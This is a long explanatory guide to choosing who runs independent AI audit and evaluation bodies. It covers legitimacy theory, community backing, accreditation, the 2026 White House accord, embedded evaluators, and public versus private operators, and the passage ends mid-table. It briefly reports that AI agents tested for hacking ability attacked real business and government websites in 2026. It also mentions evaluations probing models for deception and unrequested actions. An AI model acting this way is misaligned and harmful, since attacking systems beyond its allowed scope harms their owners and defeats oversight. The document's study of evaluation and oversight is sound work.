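# How to Choose the Operator of an Independent AI Audit or Evaluation Body

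## What does the operator of an AI audit body do, and why is the choice open?

An AI audit or evaluation body is an organisation, separate from the companies that build AI systems, that tests those systems or examines how their developers manage risk, and reports what it finds. Its operator runs it from day to day, which includes hiring testers, agreeing terms with developers and signing off reports. The operator need not be the sponsor, meaning the government, foundation or company that founded, funds or vouches for the body. Such bodies have existed for decades in financial audit and medical-device testing, but in AI they are new and there are few of them. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a US non-profit that promotes laws on outside checks of AI, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

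People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, and the two overlap. An evaluator may give a model questions or staged scenarios to find out what it can do (write working malware, for example), or whether it lies or takes actions that nobody asked for. An evaluator may also examine the developer's safety procedures without testing the model. An audit is a check against criteria stated beforehand, and it ends in a reported finding. Exploratory testing, where the tester looks for whatever goes wrong, is evaluation but not audit in this sense.

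### From test to certificate

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has a new model ready, and a hospital group wants to use it to sort referral letters by urgency. Both would like an outsider to confirm that this is safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the institutions that such a check would need. "Independent verification organisation" (IVO) is the name that recent US laws and bills give to an approved outside evaluator of AI. The paper is a proposal, and its authors work in AI evaluation, so they have a stake in how the field develops. But it is useful for seeing how many separate jobs an "independent audit" involves.

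The standard setter must first write down what a good result looks like. For the hospitals, it would decide how often the model may put an urgent letter in the routine pile, how a tester should measure this, and how the report should treat uncertainty.

Someone has to choose and pay the evaluator, and today the developer usually does both. Kalkar and colleagues would give both tasks to a fund administrator. It would collect fees from developers into a pooled fund, assign an evaluator to each job, and pay the evaluator as the work reaches agreed milestones, whatever the result.

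Before testing, the evaluator files a plan that names the exact version of the model, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence it needs. The developer holds some of that evidence (how it trained the model, what its own tests showed), and the hospitals hold some (logs, complaints, how often staff overrule the model). If either side withholds something important, the evaluator can legitimately report "insufficient evidence". Its conclusions apply only to this version in this use. A favourable finding on referral letters would not apply to discharge summaries, or to the update that the developer ships two months later.

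A certifier uses findings to formally state that a product, a company's management system or a person meets a standard. For management systems, the 2025 international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify how organisations manage AI. Kalkar and colleagues focus on certifying people. They want certifiers to examine individual testers, much as professional associations examine privacy officers. They would not certify the model itself. Instead, the public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what follows from it. The hospital group would therefore not get the yes or no it was probably hoping for.

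An accreditor gives people a reason to trust a certifier or evaluator by examining whether it is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET as a US model, a non-profit that accredits engineering and computing degrees through published criteria, peer review, periodic reassessment and appeals. A government may also designate an evaluator, which gives its work an official role, for instance by letting its reports satisfy a legal duty. Designation may rest on accreditation, but a minister can also designate a body that no accreditor has assessed. Kalkar and colleagues would let a single body decide who qualifies as an IVO and later review the quality of the IVOs' work. They would allow that body to sit outside government, where political shifts and public-sector salary caps could do it less harm.

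"Choosing the operator" can therefore mean filling any one of these posts, and each appointment limits the choice for the next. If an evaluator's staff must hold a current certificate, the organisation that writes the examination largely decides who can be an evaluator. If a fund administrator assigns the work, it can choose only from bodies that the designating authority has already approved. Disputes limit the choice further, because Kalkar and colleagues would send a contested finding to a second evaluator who had no part in the original work, and in a specialised subject there may not be one.

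The clearest constraint applies to governments. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a body that approves evaluators should not also conduct evaluations, because it would be policing its competitors or its own work. Yet a June 2026 discussion draft in the US Congress would have given the main role in licensing evaluators to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal institute that itself tests frontier models. Under this rule, CAISI would have to give up one of the two jobs, and a government that has spent years building a testing team may not want to do that.

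Six criteria serve for comparing candidates, whichever post is vacant:

- Competence: the candidate can do the technical work in question, and can show that it can.
- Standing: its legal status, record and reputation hold up among those who must rely on it.
- Independence: nobody with a stake in the finding, above all the developer, can shape it.
- Accountability: someone can review its work, correct it and, if need be, remove it.
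- Community backing: the groups that use, undergo or are affected by its work demonstrably support it.
- Governmental recognition: governments accept its authority or its findings.

The same trait can help a candidate on one of these and hurt it on another. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told the US broadcaster NPR, in the report that KPBS carried, that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the AI companies during their careers. A clearly competent group can also fail to gain recognition. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials in the Trump administration had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose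 supporters generally favour slower AI development.

### Who evaluates AI now

Small research groups do much of the best-known testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, studies what AI agents can do on their own and what risks follow. Apollo Research, a London group, looks for models that deceive the people they work for. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems more broadly.

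Among companies, Vals AI measures models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. Accenture, a very large consulting firm, recently entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Governments also have testers, such as the AI Security Institute in the UK and CAISI in the US, with which frontier developers have already formed partnerships, according to OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*.

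The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) aims instead to promote auditing and work out what it should consist of. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years in policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that he and more than 30 co-authors proposed. Level 1 is roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model. Level 4 would provide enough assurance for states to base a treaty on. An operator that is good at one level could therefore be unfit for another.

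Nearly all of the private testers depend on developers for access, whoever funds them, and this leaves them in a weak position. NPR reported a disclosure by SecureBio that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade, said that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common. An evaluator that objects to such terms can refuse the job, but no rule obliges the developer to offer better terms.

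### What changed in 2026

For years this was a matter for specialists. Then, in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traced the year's push for safety measures to that attack and noted a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier without effect. If that report is right, the company's internal checks worked up to a point, but it had no one whom management could not overrule.

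On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As part of his plan, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as its staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI offered similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

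Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Faculty's staff would try to provoke misbehaviour in the models, assess whether the models follow human intentions, and test safeguards. They would also watch training and speak directly to employees. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* noted that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers. Anthropic conceded that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, or any settled way of paying them. The same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that such evaluators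 be "meaningfully independent". Accenture's other business with Anthropic makes that demand awkward.

So a developer had chosen an operator, on a large scale, before anyone had settled the terms of the job. This was defensible, because the incidents were recent, the models were improving fast, and waiting for an accreditor might have taken years. But early arrangements tend to become the pattern for later ones.

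The US government took up the idea on 29 September, when President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted the text. If he did, the head of one of the companies to be audited wrote the audit clause.

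Under the accord's four layers, each company is to put controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, have an outsider check them again, and give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole. The clause on the outsider, printed in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Read literally, this job is closer to an accounting firm's review of a client's internal controls than to METR's evaluation of a model, and a large consultancy could easily bid for it. But "or evaluator" lets a company hire a specialist testing group instead, and the two would probably notice quite different failures.

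Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* found no penalty for companies that ignore the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, but did not name anyone or describe how it would work, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

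On 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House announced deadlines. According to its statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards it could audit against. The auditor's task, or at least its wording, has also changed, since monitoring a model's safety is a broader and more continuous job than assessing whether controls work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the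 auditors to finish.

Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, Jefferson Public Radio reported, and several US states passed laws on evaluators during 2026. But in the autumn, Kalkar and colleagues found that there were no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators, and no fund administrator. Six of the world's most powerful AI companies are due to appoint auditors by the end of December, and each can set its own criteria for deciding whether an auditor is fit for the job.

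## What makes such a body legitimate, and how can community backing be shown?

An auditor hired by one of those six companies could do careful work and still give hospitals, regulators and rival developers no reason to rely on it. Such an auditor would lack legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word, and a body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does.

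### A right to be relied on

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, wrote about bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which make rules and attach consequences to breaking them. An AI evaluator that only publishes reports claims much less authority. The comparison is fair once the law accepts its findings as meeting a legal duty, or once an accreditor can decide who may do evaluations at all. An evaluator needs something like a right to be relied on, which is narrower than a right to rule.

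That right matters because it gives people a reason to comply with a decision whatever its content. A club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks is silly. Similarly, a hospital that recognises an evaluator has a reason to act on its report even if the hospital cannot repeat the tests.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People who disagree about what is just still need to settle on some institution, and if each of them held out for the ideal one, they would get none. They also argue that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state that has little choice but to join the WTO hardly consents freely. In their view, the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights creates a strong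 presumption of legitimacy, but it is not enough by itself because it does nothing for affected people who live elsewhere.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, and member states appointed its experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accept those credentials but ask how the panel stays independent of industry and of the states themselves. The panel named its funders but did not publish the amounts or conditions of their funding, or any declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. But it does mean the panel is asking to be trusted because of who appointed it.

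Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive criteria. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which for them means above all violating basic human rights. It must provide a benefit that no feasible alternative would provide much better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its actions roughly match its stated procedures and goals. They cite research on the IMF, which in the 1990s relaxed its own lending standards for countries with powerful patrons. An evaluator that went easier on its largest client would fail the integrity criterion in the same way. A body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets and the better it meets them.

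Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the standards for legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's way of handling this is probably the most useful part of their account for AI. It is hard to establish from outside that a body is breaking its own procedures, but fairly easy to see that it refuses to release the information that would settle the question. They therefore use openness as a proxy for the other standards, and treat persistent refusal to disclose as grounds for presuming the body illegitimate. The information has to reach critics as well as official overseers, and the critics must be able to challenge the terms on which the body is held accountable, including to whom. One could ask a candidate what people would lose if it did not exist, and what it publishes that would let an unfriendly stranger check its answer.

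### Being accepted, and by whom

In a 1995 article, the sociologist Mark Suchman sorted the legitimacy that organisations have in fact into three kinds, by its source. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because they gain from it. It has moral legitimacy when people judge that it does the right thing, whoever gains. It has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted without judging it, just as people who buy a kettle rarely wonder who appointed the laboratory that tested its plug.

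A developer that supports an evaluator because its reports reassure customers is granting pragmatic legitimacy, which may not survive the first unfavorable report. A selector could therefore ask whether the candidate's current supporters have ever accepted a finding that cost them money. To assess moral legitimacy, the selector could ask which of the candidate's procedures its critics would defend. To assess cognitive legitimacy, the selector only needs to check whether people still ask why this body has the job. In AI people still do, which is healthy because a body that nobody questions can get worse for years before anyone notices.

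Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studies the European Union, distinguishes input-oriented from output-oriented arguments for legitimacy in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003). His *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) explains the terms using Lincoln's phrases, with output as government "for the people" and input as government "by the people". An evaluator can make an output-oriented argument that its tests catch dangerous faults, or an input-oriented argument that the people affected helped decide what it tests for.

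Most technical groups rely on their output for legitimacy, which is risky. Scharpf reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. An institution that justifies itself mainly by its results has little to fall back on once people think it has stopped working. An evaluator that passed a model shortly before a disaster would be in that position. Two questions about a candidate follow from Scharpf's work: what has its work prevented, and who had a say in choosing the risks it looks for?

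*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. A selector can check this by following one complaint through the candidate's office from arrival to reply.

Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) uses sustainable forestry certification to examine how a private body with no legal powers gets anyone to obey it. Non-governmental organisations had set up certification schemes without going through the state, and they used the supply chain to put pressure on companies. If a large retailer buys only certified timber, the sawmill needs certified logs, so the landowner has to change how he manages the forest. The scheme gets its authority from the retailer's refusal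 to buy uncertified timber. *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, a collection on voluntary standards, lists landowners, forest managers, producers and purchasers further down the chain as the audiences whose acceptance counts in forestry. Governments matter indirectly, because their laws apply to all of these groups.

Cashore's account suggests asking which buyers would turn down an AI product that the evaluator had not passed. At the moment, probably very few would, because a hospital group that wants a frontier model has only a handful of sellers to choose from, whereas a timber merchant can switch to another forest. Insurers may have more leverage, since they can refuse cover or raise its price.

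### An accurate body that nobody trusts, and a popular one that is wrong

We can apply these theories to two imaginary candidates for checking the model that sorts referral letters. The first is a small laboratory of former developer staff. Its tests find nearly all the urgent letters that the model would misfile, but hospitals think it is too close to the industry, and ministers dislike its funders. The second is a body that awards a badge patient groups helped to design. Hospitals display the badge and ministers praise it, but the body's tests miss half the misfiled letters.

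Suchman's measure is what audiences accept, whether or not they are right to, so by that measure the badge is legitimate and the laboratory is not. Cashore's question gives the same result, since buyers ask for the badge. On Scharpf's division, the laboratory has strong output legitimacy and weak input legitimacy, and the badge has the reverse. Only Buchanan and Keohane's standard counts directly against the badge, because it does not deliver the promised safety and a feasible alternative would do much better.

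But the same standard can also count against the laboratory, because an evaluator is useful only if somebody acts on its findings. If hospitals file its reports unread, patients are no safer. Even distrust that began as prejudice can therefore weaken the laboratory's actual claim to the job. This illustrates Scharpf's description of legitimacy as a relational concept.

Even so, the laboratory is the better starting point. It can publish its methods, add outsiders to its board and change its funders, and people may come to support it. The badge's operator could hire better testers but has little reason to find out that it needs them, and meanwhile hospitals rely on the badge and urgent letters go into the wrong pile. Every candidate should have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, and backing should help to decide among those that do. Selectors of AI evaluators seldom know in advance which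 candidates are accurate, so they will be tempted to judge by popularity instead.

### What the internet's naming rules ask for

The people who run the internet's domain names have written down what community backing should mean. Each country has a two-letter domain, such as .ke for Kenya, which only one organisation can manage at a time. In 1994 Jon Postel, who ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the office that keeps the master list of domains, published the rules for choosing that manager in a short document called RFC 1591.

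Under those rules, the manager is a trustee for the country and for internet users in general, and claims to own the domain are inappropriate. The manager must treat everyone who requests a name fairly and run the service competently. Its administrative contact must live in the country. The "significantly interested parties" should also agree that the manager is the right organisation. Postel's policy was to have rivals settle disagreements among themselves, and IANA would step in only if a manager had seriously misbehaved. When a domain changes hands, the old and new managers must both confirm that they agree.

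RFC 1591 did not define who counts as significantly interested. Governments have an advisory committee at ICANN, the non-profit that now coordinates domain names. In principles issued in 2000 and revised in 2005, the committee held that final authority over public policy for a country's domain rests with that country's government. But under later ICANN guidance, interested parties include both the government and anyone else who can show a direct and legitimate stake in how the domain runs.

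Practice has not always followed the rules. In 2001 ICANN transferred Australia's domain, .au, to a new body that the Australian government had endorsed. Robert Elz, the computer scientist who had managed the domain since the 1980s, had not agreed to the transfer.

Two features of these rules are worth borrowing for AI. The candidate must show that the interested parties agree, so silence does not count in its favour, and those with a stake must be identified before supporters are counted. But a country's borders help define who has a stake, and AI has no equivalent boundary. The people with a stake in a referral-sorting model include patients, doctors and developers in several countries, and many of them will not know the model exists.

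There is also only one .ke domain, whereas several evaluators can operate at the same time, and a hospital that distrusts one can read another's report. Requiring broad agreement therefore makes more sense for an accreditor or a fund administrator, since there may be only one, than for each evaluator.

### Letters, seats, consultations and vetoes

When ICANN chose an operator for .org in 2002, it treated support from users as one factor. Candidates can show such support with letters, but they can collect these in a week and signing one takes little effort, so a large number may show only that the candidate has a good mailing list or gives grants. Letters are stronger evidence if the signatories disclose any money they receive from the candidate and commit to something, such as supplying test data or using the findings in their own purchasing. A selector can also telephone a few organisations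 that did not write.

Elected seats on a governing board give supporters some power, but only if the right people can vote. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people took part, registration drives in a few countries had a large effect on who was eligible, and ICANN soon dropped direct elections. The Forest Stewardship Council guards against this by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight, so that timber companies cannot win by enrolling more members. An AI body could give developers, users and affected groups equal blocks of votes. It would still have to decide who represents affected groups such as patients, and a group with one seat in nine can lose every vote even though it is publicly listed as a backer.

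Open consultation reaches people whom nobody thought to invite, but volunteers cannot answer every question at length as well-paid staff can. Responses are also easy to fake. After the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on its rules for internet providers in 2017, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake, and that broadband companies had funded millions of them. Even an honest consultation leaves the decision with whoever called it. Buchanan and Keohane would at least make that party justify its more controversial decisions in public, in time for critics to respond.

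Of these devices, only a veto guarantees that a group cannot be overruled, which also makes it the most attractive to anyone who wants to block a strict operator. Buchanan and Keohane object to requiring every state's consent because it would give tyrannies a veto, and a veto for every developer would have a similar flaw. OpenAI already has something close to a veto over individual testers. When it announced four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer may have real security reasons to exclude somebody, but it should have to give them in writing, within a deadline, to a party that can overrule it.

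### What the public and the experts have backed

Polls collected by Kalkar and colleagues show that most Americans want some kind of outside check on AI. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured making developers meet "independent safety standards" even if that slowed AI development. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey reported by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models.

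Kalkar and colleagues report that 56% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Fathom would trust "independent subject matter experts" to set the safeguards. In the same survey, 67% had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% thought them an important first step. Fathom campaigns for laws that create IVOs, so it had an interest in the answers. That doesn't make the figures false, but few respondents can have had a view of IVOs before the pollster described them, so the description matters a great deal. "Independent subject matter experts" is also a flattering label, and it would be useful to know how many people would still choose these experts on learning that they used to work for the developers.

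Support for IVOs looks less specific when they are compared with alternatives. In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues also cite, respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse. They rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. Polls like these can show a legislature that voters would welcome outside checks, but they don't help anyone choose between METR and Accenture, because the published questions are about a kind of body and don't name any operator.

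Specialists made their own views known in the September letter on embedded evaluators, whose signatories Jefferson Public Radio later put at more than 200. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out their five conditions:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
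- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to go straight to the developer's board. The developer may redact only to protect a short list of interests, and only for a limited time.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue when such conclusions appear.
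- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for the data of customers and other outsiders.

The signatories are an impressive and fairly broad group. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the face-recognition bias researcher Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. The heads of Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI also signed, as did staff of METR and SecureBio and Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Many signatories therefore work for organisations that could win contracts under these conditions, while the rule against other significant business would count against a large consultancy like Accenture. That rule may well be right. But few signatories represent hospitals, patients or ordinary users, so the list shows support from a profession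 more than from a community.

The letter's signatories all signed in a personal capacity and endorsed five conditions without naming an operator. No candidate can honestly cite the letter as support for itself, but anyone can ask a candidate whether it meets the conditions.

The letter's influence on developers has been modest so far. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" that same month. In November, OpenAI announced terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Mother Jones, Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new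 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter, but two months later his organisation accepted much less than the letter had asked for. That was perhaps sensible, since partial access can still reveal serious faults. It also shows that 200 signatures can achieve little when the other side controls access and the signatories haven't agreed how to respond to a poor offer.

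### Taking part and having control

Candidates also often list partners, such as universities, government institutes and community groups in many countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework, PAAI, for finding out what such partners actually control. The acronym stands for power, access, adequacy and independence.

They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide which harms to test for and how to score the results. They distinguish setting the framework from contributing content to someone else's, such as test questions in a particular language. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. The access question is how long the arrangement lasts and who can end it. Adequacy covers both technical rigour and fit with the place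 where people will use the system. Independence means that an evaluator can choose its targets, run and repeat its tests, publish, and keep operating without needing anyone's goodwill.

Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Three researchers coded each case separately from public documents, then resolved their differences. In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. One of these tested a model that reads ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, but a team in Barcelona did all the analysis. The analysis needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of hardware does not explain the division of work.

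In five more, African teams led the design but did not control the means to test models. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly with free credits from OpenAI. In the remaining three, African teams led the design and had at least some control of infrastructure. The study rates two of these as highly independent. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of high-end computing under a foundation grant. The other was a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets, which had no specific funding.

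No project with design authority alone was rated above partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also code a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's credits as only partly under it. That is reasonable while the grant lasts, but a foundation can decline to renew it.

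Poverty might explain all this, so they also looked at the three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes had published: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. They coded what each member did, which gave 29 records for ten institutes. In the table, "helped" means an institute has a recorded role but no record of running a model. The pilot's report named only its three leaders.

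| Institute | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Helped |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
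| France | Not named | Helped, with a new benchmark | Ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Helped | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Helped | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Helped | Helped |
| Kenya | Not named | Helped | Helped, with new tasks |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya, the only African member, first labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the later agent exercise, it built ten new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are credited as co-authors of the report. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring guides. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

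In the agent exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorer. The records do not prove that this division of work caused the errors.

The table shows that Canada ran no models either, which weakens any explanation based simply on national wealth. Canada and Kenya may each have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis. The published reports don't show whether they did, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They do show that an institute can be a named member and a credited co-author without any documented power to rerun the test.

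A selector can ask the same questions of a candidate that advertises its partners. Did any partner lead part of the work, including the scoring? Could it run the models itself, publish separately and keep the tools afterwards? For Kenya in the agent exercise, the public record shows co-authorship and new tasks, but no right to rerun or reuse anything. The standards deserve the same scrutiny. The September signatories cited AEF-1 as an example of good terms, but Adan and colleagues point out that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the infrastructure to meet them.

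## Should the operator be a public agency, a company, a non-profit or an international body?

The institutes that led those joint tests belong to governments, whereas METR is a non-profit and Accenture is a company with shareholders. Each type of operator has strengths that are hard for the others to match. Unlike a consultancy, a government can pass a law that makes a developer hand over its training records, but it may struggle to hire anyone who can interpret them. A consultancy can hire those people within weeks.

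### What each form can and cannot do

The table gives the usual position of each form, though a statute or a generous donor can change it.

| | Public agency | Company | Non-profit | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can compel evidence if a statute allows it | Only what a contract or licence grants | Only what a contract or licence grants | Only what member states have agreed |
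| Access to secrets | Staff can hold security clearances | Needs clearances and usually the developer's consent | Needs clearances and usually the developer's consent | States may distrust each other's nationals |
| Pay and recruitment | Salary caps | Can match industry pay and raise capital | Depends on grants or fees | Depends on members' contributions |
| Speed | Slow to expand | Quick to expand | Quick to act, slow to grow | Slow, because states must agree |
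| Exposure to politics | High | Lower, unless it needs a licence | Lower, though ministers may dislike its donors | High, from several governments |
| Exposure to clients | Low, though staff may want jobs in the industry | High | High if developers choose it or control its access | Low |

Legal powers matter most when a developer does not want to cooperate. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator from METR. An agency with a statutory power to question staff would have less trouble getting answers.

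A public agency's main weakness is its exposure to politics. In 2026 the US Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss agency leaders without giving a reason, even where a statute makes the agency independent. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, concludes that no legal design can protect a federal regulator from changes of government. That may be true in the US, but other countries can still give the heads of their regulators secure terms of office.

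An international body has only the powers that states give it, though it may seem the natural choice for a product that people use everywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned, and a state can refuse particular inspectors. Such agreements are also slow to reach. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites an attempt to harmonise the rules for medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, largely because governments could not coordinate the necessary changes to their own laws. For now, an international body is therefore more plausible as a place where national testers compare methods than as the operator of the tests.

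The difference between a company and a non-profit is smaller than it looks. A non-profit has no shareholders to please, but it still has a reason to be lenient if a developer chooses it and can decline to invite it back. Hadfield and Clark point out that universities and hospitals compete hard for business, although many are non-profits. Who appoints the evaluator may therefore matter more than whether it is a company or a non-profit.

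### How nine industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sort auditors roughly into public bodies, private bodies that the state appoints, private bodies that the audited company selects, and the company's own internal team. They divide every audit into three tasks: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then examined nine existing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU, and derived a method for deciding who should do what.

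The choice of operator depends first on how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical when the risk is more uncertain, outsiders could be hurt more badly, the company's claims cost more to check, and the evidence is more sensitive. Where these are high, the auditor should be a public body or one appointed by the state. Stein and colleagues would let a company select its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standard.

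The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A public body will probably need private help if there are thousands of products to check, but it may manage alone if a few large companies make all the products.

In step three, the government matches auditors to tasks. It can split one audit among several bodies, for example by letting a private laboratory collect evidence that an agency then judges.

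Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the four elements of criticality, and also on market concentration, rarity of the necessary skills and public attention. The table shows the averages.

| Audit | Average rating | What the public body does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three tasks |
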